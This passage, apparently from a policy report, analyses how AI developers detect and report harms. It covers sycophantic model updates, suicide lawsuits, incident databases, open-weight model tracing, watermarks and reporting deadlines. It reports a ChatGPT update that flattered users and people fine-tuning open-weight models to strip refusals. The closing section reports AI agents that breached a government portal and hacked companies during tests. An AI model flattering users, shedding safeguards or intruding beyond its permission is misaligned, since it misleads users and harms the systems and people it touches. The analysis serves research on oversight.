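The users' response was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Flattery would then look like an improvement in an A/B test that relied on the same ratings. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company has since promised to treat problems with a model's personality or behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

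This problem was unusually easy to detect because every user got the new version within two days, the flattery was visible in single answers, and OpenAI knew which earlier version to compare it with. By 27 April the company had recognised a fault in the model's behaviour, but it did not report in its account whether the update harmed any users, so the detection delay for such harm is unknown.

### Deaths that became public through lawsuits

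Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. His parents sued OpenAI 137 days later, on 26 August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company. OpenAI released the April update about two weeks after his death, so the update cannot have contributed to it.

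The interval between death and lawsuit was slightly longer in a more recent case. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Lebanese security forces began examining his devices, but his family went three months without information. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced its lawsuit on 16 October, almost six months after the death. OpenAI may have learned of either death before the family sued, so these intervals don't measure how long it took to detect the harm.

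In both cases the conversations had passed through OpenAI's service. But the only record a death leaves there is that the messages stop, and users stop writing for many harmless reasons. OpenAI's monitoring could still have detected the danger beforehand. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content, and says it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

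OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said in the filing that he told ChatGPT he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company adds that the family's complaint used selected parts of his chats that need more context.

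His earlier suicidal thoughts suggest that his risk was already high, but ChatGPT could still have increased it. A bad answer may matter most to someone who is already vulnerable. A harmful answer in the transcript would not prove that he would have lived without it. The court has to decide whether ChatGPT made a difference in his case, and population data could only show how often such conversations do.

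*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a legal commentary, expects claims of negligence and wrongful death to depend on causation and on the facts of each case. They may take a long time to resolve:

- **January 2026:** Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, according to a CNN report cited by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A settlement leaves the question of causation open.
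- **April 2026:** A federal judge refused to pause a case over a man who killed his mother and himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI faced about two dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had led people to harm themselves or others. Lawyers for the plaintiffs expected at least 50, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, who thought the litigation could stretch for years.
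- **October 2026:** Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, also count five new private complaints.
- **1 December 2026:** Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability.

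### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of users who show signs of a mental health crisis or of unusual attachment to ChatGPT. The last column of the table applies those shares to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported four months later in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

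| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The rows overlap, because one user can show several signs. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%. The share of users in the second row covers only explicit signs, so it could also miss people who hint at their intentions. OpenAI warns that its methods will keep changing and that later figures may not be comparable.

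Newer percentages are hard to find. The company's February 2026 update contains none, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, still relies on the 0.15% figure. Mengesha and colleagues report that Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026.

These estimates do not show how much harm ChatGPT causes. OpenAI could find the same 0.15% if ChatGPT drove people to despair, if it comforted people who were already desperate, or if it made no difference. Many people come to chatbots because they are in distress. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults under 50 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. If more people did this, the share of users in crisis could rise even if the chatbot was helping them.

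OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines for conversations about mental health. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The improvement may well have helped users, but the estimate doesn't show that it did, because OpenAI measured the quality of the model's responses and not their effect on users' health.

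### Designs that could establish causation

The most convincing design would randomly assign users to two versions of a model and compare the groups' health afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in their background risk. But detecting rare harms requires very large groups. If one user in 10,000 has a psychiatric emergency each month, then for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, the developer would need about 236,000 users in each group. For the same chance of detecting a 10% increase, it would need about 16.5 million in each.

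A developer could not ethically assign people to a version it believed to be harmful, but it often doesn't know which of two versions is safer. It can also learn from a staggered release, which gives the new version to some regions earlier than others. Suppose psychiatric emergencies rise from 40 to 46 per 100,000 people in a region that gets the new version, and from 50 to 52 in a region still waiting for it. The estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 per 100,000. This assumes the rates in both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The method also needs a long enough gap between releases, but OpenAI's April 2025 update reached everyone within two days.

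Both designs require data on what happened to users outside the chat. Hospitals and death registries have this data, but not records of who used which model. Researchers could link the two sets of records with the users' consent, or through a trusted body that returns only totals. Requiring consent would probably skew the sample, because people in crisis may be less likely to agree. Linking the records would also take time, since death records can take months to become complete.

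In a case-control study, researchers find people who have had, for example, a first episode of mania, and compare their earlier use of chatbots with that of similar people who have not. A few hundred participants may be enough even for a rare harm. The main danger is mistaking an early symptom for a cause, since people who are becoming manic often sleep little and may spend those nights talking to a chatbot. Researchers would have to count only use from well before the first symptoms, which requires old records or a reliable memory.

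OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update compared versions of the model, but it included only a small number of users and measured their approval and usage instead of their health. Other research relies on people's accounts of their experiences. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* analyzes Reddit discussions and surveys people who had psychiatric diagnoses or serious mental health problems. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used chatbots during a mental health crisis, says that the prevalence and causes of harmful incidents "remain unclear". Such accounts can suggest how a harm comes about, but participants cannot know how they would have fared without the chatbot, and those who died cannot take part.

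### What public incident databases miss

Without health data, researchers often turn to public databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news stories. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6892* (2025), for example, is a copy of OpenAI's statement on the Raine lawsuit, filed under the incident it concerns. A developer that follows the news would learn little from such an entry. The databases might still reveal whether a type of harm is becoming more common, but the number of reports depends on three things:

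reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Reports of harm rise by a factor of 3.3 if use triples, harm per use falls by 45%, and journalists become twice as likely to report each case. A reader who saw only the reports would conclude that the technology was becoming more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors in conversations where US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The table shows how much the trend depends on the source.

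| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, estimated harmful cases in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| OECD incident monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimate from usage data, harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimate from usage data, all conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |

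Two general entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis, produced nearly all of the large rise in the second row. In the usage estimates, harmful conversations grew about 1.7-fold while all such conversations tripled, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify this as "mitigating", meaning that each use is becoming safer while total harm grows. After allowing for uncertainty, the probability of that classification in their model is only 58.6%.

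Even that may be too confident. The calculation applies OpenAI's 0.15% from October 2025 to every week of both years and to every company's chatbot, so the growth in conversations reflects only the growth in users. The harmful share comes from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI says the error rates in those tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so the 4 million is probably much too high. The downward trend is more credible, because an error that inflates both years equally does not affect it. Yearly totals would also hide the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because it lasted only a few days.

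*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the AI Incident Database against better records, which California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. The companies must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The database received its reports of self-driving incidents an average of 170 days after the event. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. A few very late reports can raise an average without affecting a median, so the real difference may be smaller, but a viral fake video is clearly easier to notice than a gradual harm.

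The monthly number of incidents in the database was barely correlated with the number of collisions (0.123). Shifting the dates to allow for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199. Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion or a stable level of harm. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although the collision reports showed some harm in every month.

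The number of self-driving incidents in the database was roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline could have been due to chance. Chatbots have no public measure of use equivalent to mileage. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from how many people had bookmarked the software on the code-sharing site GitHub. They conclude that experts should interpret the databases with knowledge of how people use each technology. In their own trial, they found two important changes in California's self-driving industry by reading the incident reports, but they had already analysed the collision data, so the test was not blind.

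### A method from drug safety

Drug regulators also receive reports without knowing how many people took a drug or how many cases went unreported. One of their methods, the reporting odds ratio, avoids the missing count of users by comparing reports with other reports. It tests whether a particular symptom makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A developer could use it to compare a new model version with older ones:

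| Complaints received | Mention mania | Mention something else |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 970 |
| Older versions | 100 | 9,900 |

The ratio is (30 / 970) / (100 / 9,900), or about 3.1. The odds that a complaint mentions mania are therefore about three times as high for the new version. To see whether this could be chance, analysts calculate the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

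√(1/30 + 1/970 + 1/100 + 1/9,900) ≈ 0.21

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0 to 4.6. Analysts commonly treat a lower limit above 1 as a signal worth investigating if there are at least a few reports. The developer could calculate the ratio every week from its own complaints, which would be much quicker than waiting for a newspaper or a court.

The ratio does not show that the new version causes mania, and publicity can easily distort it. Suppose a news story about the new version doubled its mania complaints from 15 to 30. Without the story, the ratio would have been about 1.5, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.6, which would not have been a signal. Unrelated complaints also affect the ratio. If the developer fixed a billing fault and the new version's other complaints halved, the ratio would double although nobody's health had changed.

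The method also depends on consistent reports. Drug reports name the product and use standard terms for symptoms, but a chatbot user may not know which version wrote an answer, and families may describe the same symptoms differently, for example as "mania" or "obsession". The developer can often add the version from its own records, and a model could sort the complaints into standard categories. Even with consistent reports, the ratio will be close to 1 if the old and new versions make users ill equally often, however many people they harm. To detect that harm, the developer would need to compare its users with people who do not use its model.

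## Open-weight models, where the developer receives no records

Once people download an open-weight model, they run it on their own or rented computers, and the developer never sees their requests or the model's outputs. The developer has no account to suspend and no action log to search, and it may not know which modified version ran. Often it also receives no complaints and cannot tell which version each user had, so it cannot compare complaints about two versions.

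If the software company in the clinic example had run an open-weight model on its own servers, the delete command would never have passed through the developer's systems, and the developer would have had nothing to search on day 30. But the software company would have known which model it had installed, so attribution might have taken less than 11 days.

### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on its own servers. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. Even if Hugging Face removed the file, people could keep using and sharing their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers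 cannot guarantee that users of open-weight models will install a fix. Early detection is therefore less useful to these developers, who can warn users and change the next model but can't stop the harm themselves.

The developer's monitors are also easy to avoid. A developer can publish a filter for harmful requests alongside the model, but anyone running the model can switch it off. Users can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and Casper and colleagues report that people have done this to thousands of open-weight text models. A deployer may even weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can have this effect. The resulting failure might never have appeared in the developer's own tests.

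### Private copies, hosted models and derivatives

How a developer could still learn of a harm depends on where the model runs and whether somebody has changed it.

| Situation | Who may hold records | Likely source of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Private copy | The person or organisation running it | Victims, or security researchers who recover files from an attacked machine |
| Model served by a hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company, or investigators who trace requests to it |
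| Derivative made by others | Whoever runs it, and the website that distributes it | Researchers who examine the derivative or its outputs |

An honest deployer running a private copy of the model can report a mistake by its own agent, but a criminal will not report deliberate misuse. Download records help little, because a list of everyone who downloaded a popular model would contain far too many names, and the offender may have copied the file from someone else. The list is more useful if the developer approves each user before the download, although an approved user can still pass the model on.

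A company that hosts an open-weight model is in much the same position as the developer of a closed model. It can see which account sent a request, may keep the text, and can suspend the customer. But it may have no duty to tell the model's developer, and because many competing services can run the same model, a campaign spread across five of them could look small to each.

Derivatives also run privately or on hosted servers, but a fault in one may come from its parent model or from later changes. An investigator can check by giving both models the same request. If both fail, the parent probably had the flaw, and other derivatives may share it. If only the derivative fails, the fine-tuning is the more likely cause. A merged model, which combines the parameters of several models, can have parents from different developers, who may not know that it exists.

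Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, suggest that developers look for indirect signs of harm by tracking abuse of similar closed models, examining published derivatives, and sharing warnings with other companies. A developer can discover a kind of misuse this way but is unlikely to identify a particular victim.

### How investigators identified open-weight models

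In the clearest case, the attackers used a hosted model. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, learned of emails that impersonated a ministry official and carried malware. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) reports that the malware, LAMEHUG, contained written descriptions of tasks, such as collecting documents, and sent them through Hugging Face's service to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The model turned the descriptions into commands, which the malware ran on the victim's computer.

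The recovered program thus identified both the model and the service. The security company Splunk also reconstructed the commands by intercepting the model's answers to the stored requests. Cato Networks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025) estimates that the attackers used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens and dates the Ukrainian team's public report to 17 July. Hugging Face, unlike Alibaba, could presumably have looked up the accounts behind those tokens. Alibaba's staff could still have learned of the misuse by following the Ukrainian reports, a week after the emergency team did.

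In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) found samples of PromptLock, a program that could steal and encrypt files, on VirusTotal. It determined that the program used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, software for running models on one's own machine. ESET called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware but had not seen it in any attack. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned two days after the announcement that PromptLock was a research prototype. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NYU researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET had identified the model correctly, but there was no harm for OpenAI to report.

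Identifying a derivative from its outputs is much harder. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) examines a Russian influence network that set up more than 300 fake websites in 2025. Its researchers had no recovered program, so they combined several weaker clues:

- Some articles still contained the model's remarks to its user, including one that gave January 2023 as the end of its training data.
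- A server linked to the network's operator, John Mark Dougan, had a login page for software commonly used with self-hosted models.
- A script visible in Dougan's television interview called Ollama.
- Dougan had spoken of using an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama.

The researchers named two uncensored derivatives of Llama as likely candidates for the model Dougan ran, partly because they were the most popular. The evidence that he hosted the model himself is fairly strong, but the evidence that it was either of these derivatives is weak. The researchers give March 2023 as the end of the parent model's training data, although they note that a model's output about this date can be wrong. They also call the parent Llama 3 in one passage and Llama 3.1 in another. Dougan had asked a Russian state news agency for articles to use in fine-tuning, so his model may not match any public file.

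Investigators can trace images using a classifier trained to recognise different generators. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes researchers whose classifier gave a 99% likelihood that some of the campaign's images came from Flux, a generator by the German company Black Forest Labs. But the score doesn't show where the generator ran. Users can download and modify Flux, and the chatbot Grok 2 also used an image model from the same company, as CBS News reported. An investigator might therefore identify the developer without knowing who, if anyone, had a record of the request.

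All these identifications relied on material that the operators left behind or published. More careful operators would leave less, and some attacks may need no outside service. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., University of Toronto) showed that local open-weight models can drive software that spreads itself between computers and adapts to each one.

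### Marks built into the weights

The usual text watermark is of little use here because the software that runs the model adds it, and the user controls that software. The developer instead has to train the watermark into the model's weights before releasing them, and the watermark has to survive any changes users make to the model.

OpenMark, a method by Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, trains the model to favour certain words and adapts the detector to the preferences that the model actually learns. On unmodified models it detected 92% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detection fell sharply after the team modified the models, even though the test allowed a false-positive rate of 5%:

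| Change to the model | OpenMark | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps of fine-tuning | 70% | 48% |
| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning | 37% | 23% |
| Merging at a ratio of 0.5 | 57% | 34% |

Users can unintentionally erase the watermark by fine-tuning the model on ordinary text. Such text contains favoured and unfavoured words in their normal proportions, so the model learns to write normally again. The watermark survived when Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a model on watermarked text instead.

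A detection rate of 37% gives an investigator only modest evidence. Suppose one in ten suspicious letters came from a marked model that somebody had fine-tuned for 1,500 steps. The test would flag 37% of those letters and 5% of the others, so only about 45% of the flagged letters would have come from that model. Because the developer keeps the detector secret, the investigator would have to send the letters to the developer, which could be useful because it would alert the developer to a suspected harm.

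Other methods may last longer. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds the watermark into the model's final layer and reports better resistance to fine-tuning than earlier methods, but it leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work. Without them, an investigator cannot say how likely a false match is. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first such watermark designed to survive merging, and tests it over several rounds of merging with different fine-tuned models.

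Developers can also implant a fingerprint, typically a secret question to which only their model gives a certain answer. Some of these are much more durable:

- *R-CoT* (2026) reports that its mark, which also responds to a trigger, remained detectable at least 95% of the time after fine-tuning on mathematics problems.
- In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), nearly all the tested models with 3 or 7 billion parameters kept their fingerprints after three passes through new training data. The test covered only ten marked copies of each model.
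- *DNF* (2026) fine-tuned models twice more on 5,000 examples each time. One older fingerprint, IF, still worked every time, and another, HashChain, never did.
- The fingerprint in *ForgetMark* (2026) gradually faded as fine-tuning continued.

*DNF* found that IF fingerprints survived merging fairly well, whereas *KinGuard* (2026) found that merging rapidly erased a version of IF. The tests used different models and merging methods, so a developer would need to test a fingerprint on its own model, after the kinds of changes users are likely to make.

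The larger problem is that a secret question works only if the investigator can put it to the running model, and a criminal with a private copy won't allow that. Police who seize the computer can ask the question, but they can also compare the model file with public ones. An exact copy has the same checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file. If the copy was modified, they can test whether its parameters were derived from a known model's. Casper and colleagues say that comparing two models this way takes little computation, but that mapping the relationships among all the models on Hugging Face would require millions of comparisons. Current methods also handle merged and distilled models poorly.

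A developer could trace a leaked model to one person by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, but this cannot work when everybody downloads the same file. *CLMTracing* (2025) tests marks that identify individual users in models that write code. In its worst case, half of the marks survived fine-tuning.

Few developers seem to have adopted any of these marks. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and for several image and video generators, and found no mention of techniques for tracing a model's origin. A developer might still use one without disclosing it.

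### Outside inspection and a central view of use

Open weights make it easier to explain a failure once somebody has noticed it. Researchers can run the exact model, repeat the request and examine its internal calculations without asking the developer for access. For Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, analysts ran the PromptLock program on a virtual computer with the same downloadable model. Outsiders cannot do this with the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI withdrew it. Reproducing a failure still requires the original request and settings. PromptLock contained its requests, but a fake news article usually doesn't include the request that produced it.

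Harm is easier to notice in a closed service because one company can look for patterns across many conversations. But the company has to choose to look for them, and outsiders depend on what it publishes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 transparency index in which developers averaged 15% for disclosing the effects of their models. The report also says that developers of open-weight models were more transparent on average, especially about how they built their models.

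A developer's central view of usage probably speeds detection more than researchers' access to the weights does, because researchers cannot reproduce a failure that nobody has reported. Developers can keep some of this advantage by delaying the release of the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered it more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Records from this period could reveal early misuse, but careful offenders can avoid being recorded by waiting until they can download the weights.

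### Deadlines that depend on strangers

In their October 2026 memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang argue that developers of open-weight models cannot observe incidents themselves, so incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including hosting companies, deployers and people who publish derivatives. They also want cheaper ways to report, common reporting standards and strong conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules matter because a hosting company that reports a harm may be admitting that its own checks failed.

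New York will accept incident reports from the public as well as developers. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. A victim may struggle to provide the last two. The model's version and a copy of the file would help the developer most, but the list doesn't specifically include either.

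Suppose a derivative of a large open-weight model contributes to a reportable harm on day 0. A security company recovers the model on day 40 and publishes its findings on day 47, and the developer's staff read them on day 60. If the findings are convincing enough to count as discovery, California's 15-day reporting deadline falls on day 75. If the findings support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred, New York's 72-hour deadline falls on day 63. If the staff miss the publication and first hear of the case from a journalist on day 200, both deadlines fall 140 days later.

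The developer may also be unable to say much in its report. According to the governor's memo on the agreed amendments, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. This removes one excuse for waiting, since the developer can report before it knows who made the derivative or how. But the state may receive a report that adds little to what the security company has already published.

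Many open-weight models fall outside these deadlines because both state laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token of training text. At that rate, a model the size of the one in LAMEHUG, with 32 billion parameters, would reach the threshold only after training on about 520 trillion tokens, far more than such models normally use. Alibaba would therefore probably have had no duty under SB 53 to report the LAMEHUG attack, even if it had caused a catastrophe in California. Matias and Zhang object that a threshold based on training operations cannot account for the risks of agents, which depend on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them.

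## What short reporting deadlines cost in false alarms

A reporting deadline can expire before the developer knows whether its model was involved. In the clinic's case, New York's 72 hours would end on day 33, but the developer does not finish attribution until day 41. The developer can report based on weak evidence, investigate first and risk being late, or avoid learning enough to trigger the deadline.

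### When a report is worth making

Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability p that its model contributed to a reportable harm. A false report costs $50,000, counting the developer's time, the agency's time and the damage to any customer wrongly blamed. Never reporting a real case costs $950,000, mostly because the same fault goes on to harm other people. These figures are invented, but only their ratio matters. The expected cost of reporting is (1 − p) × $50,000, and the expected cost of silence is p × $950,000, so reporting is cheaper when

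p > F / (F + M) = 50,000 / (50,000 + 950,000) = 5%

Here F is the loss from a false report and M is the loss from a missed one. Just above this threshold, the developer should still report, even though about 19 in 20 reports would be false.

The threshold for reporting changes if the developer can investigate first. Suppose an investigation costs $10,000, which the developer must also spend if it reports at once, and the delay costs $300,000 if the harm is real. Reporting at once then has a lower expected cost than investigating first when p exceeds 50,000 / (50,000 + 300,000), or about 14%. Investigating has a lower expected cost than dropping the case when p exceeds 10,000 / (950,000 − 300,000), or about 1.5%.

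| Probability that the model contributed | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | Drop the case |
| 1.5% to 14% | Investigate, and report if confirmed |
| Above 14% | Report now and investigate afterwards |

In the earlier base-rate example, 47% of the alarms from two independent checks were correct. If such alarms concerned reportable harm, each would justify an immediate report. When the second check repeated 5% of the first one's mistakes, the share of correct alarms fell to 1.8%, and an alarm would justify only an investigation.

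This calculation includes costs to everyone. A developer that considers only its own costs will give less weight to future victims and more to fines. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If an unreported incident had a 10% chance of being discovered, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000. With the same $50,000 cost for a false report, the developer would report only if the probability that the incident was real exceeded 33%. Under the original maximum, the threshold would have been about 5%.

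Such a developer may lose least by avoiding the discovery that starts California's deadline. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar incentive for a company to do a risk assessment badly, or skip it, when a reporting duty arises only from that assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

### Crying wolf

Raising fines for failing to report would give developers more reason to report, but it can also make the reports less useful. The economist Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) shows how, using a model of money-laundering enforcement. Banks watch transactions and report suspicious ones, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious, until the reports no longer help the government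 tell criminals from other customers.

The same thing could happen with AI incidents. Suppose developers have 1,000 suspicious cases, of which 100 have a 40% chance of being real and 900 have a 2% chance. If developers report only cases with at least a 33% chance of being real, an agency receives 100 reports, 40 of them true. If heavy fines push that threshold below 2%, it receives all 1,000, and 58 are true. An agency that can investigate only 100, and can't tell the strong cases from the weak ones, then finds about six real incidents instead of 40.

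Takáts proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. He found that the US record fit his model, since banks filed more reports as fines rose, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. This is weak evidence, because much else about enforcement changed in those years. For AI incidents, a simpler remedy might be to have developers state how confident they are that their model caused harm, and why. The agency could then read the 100 strong cases first, so the other 900 would do little to obscure them.

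### Experience in four other fields

Mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI is too new to have produced much evidence. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted it by July 2025. Other fields have required reporting for years or decades.

| Reports | Deadline | Volume | Evidence of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
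| Personal data breaches, EU | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | About 443 a day | No common measure |
| Suspicious transactions, US banks and other financial firms | 30 days from detection; 60 if no suspect is known | 4.6 million in fiscal 2023 | About 4% led to police follow-up at the median bank in one survey |
| Online child abuse, US platforms | As soon as reasonably possible after actual knowledge | 36.2 million in 2023; 20.5 million in 2024 | Roughly 5–8% led to arrests, by US estimates |
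| Medical devices, US manufacturers | 30 days from awareness; 5 working days in urgent cases | Over 2 million a year | No common measure |

The figure for data breaches comes from the law firm DLA Piper's survey for the year to January 2026. The 72-hour rule allows an organisation to supply information in stages, and some organisations report more than they have to. In September 2018, four months after the rule took effect, the UK's deputy information commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that the regulator was getting about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to the regulator's staff that the breach did not have to be reported. Each of these false alarms took a phone call, which costs much less than the $50,000 in the example.

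The EU may relax this rule. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October. They want to extend the deadline from 72 hours to 96 and reconsider which breaches organisations must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The change is not yet law because the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. An extra day would make little difference to an investigation that takes weeks. A higher threshold for reporting would probably reduce the number of reports much more.

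Bank reports come closest to what Takáts feared. The 4% follow-up rate is from a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group with an interest in lighter rules. Follow-up is also an incomplete measure of a report's usefulness, because police can search the stored reports years later without contacting the bank. Still, the banks had 30 days to investigate each case, so a longer deadline evidently does not prevent many weak reports if failing to report is risky enough.

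Platforms' reports of child abuse show how a hasty report can cause delay later. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police were overwhelmed, partly because many reports lacked the details needed to tell urgent cases from trivial ones. If a platform's software flags a file and the report does not say that an employee viewed it, US police may need a warrant to open it, so a few minutes of human review before reporting could save days. The clearing house that receives the reports has also begun to combine related ones, which explains part of the fall in reports since 2023. Its 20.5 million reports in 2024 covered about 29 million incidents.

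The best evidence on whether companies meet reporting deadlines comes from medical devices. Everhart and colleagues (2025), writing in *The BMJ*, examined about 4.4 million reports from manufacturers between 2019 and 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within 30 days of learning of the event and 9% after more than six months. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates. Many reports therefore arrive late even under an established rule with a fairly generous deadline. These figures also exclude any delay before a hospital told the manufacturer about the event.

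### Where the comparison with AI fails

Serious AI incidents are far rarer than any of these reports. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The database misses many incidents, but an agency could easily read a few hundred reports a year. Overload is a real danger only if developers must report individual users or minor events, because a large service could generate thousands of such reports a day.

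Banks and platforms can also tell more easily whether their service was involved. A suspicious transfer passed through the bank's accounts, and an illegal image is on the platform's servers, so they are seldom wrong about their involvement, though they may be wrong about whether a crime occurred. An AI developer is often unsure whether harm occurred and whether its model was involved.

Medical devices are more like AI models in this respect, because the manufacturer does not see what happens in the hospital. US rules therefore require hospitals to tell the manufacturer within ten working days about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. An equivalent duty on AI deployers would apply directly to the clinic and its software company, unlike a shorter deadline for the developer.

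### What an early report can achieve

An early report helps most when the victim doesn't know about the harm, as with the organisations that didn't know Anthropic's models had attacked them during tests until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face had less need of such a warning because, according to KQED, it had already detected and stopped the intrusion itself.

Waiting for certainty delayed OpenAI's warning to the Australian government. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for Medicare statistics, and that OpenAI took a month after discovering the breach to tell the government. It then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings rather than wait until its investigation was complete. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies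 during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

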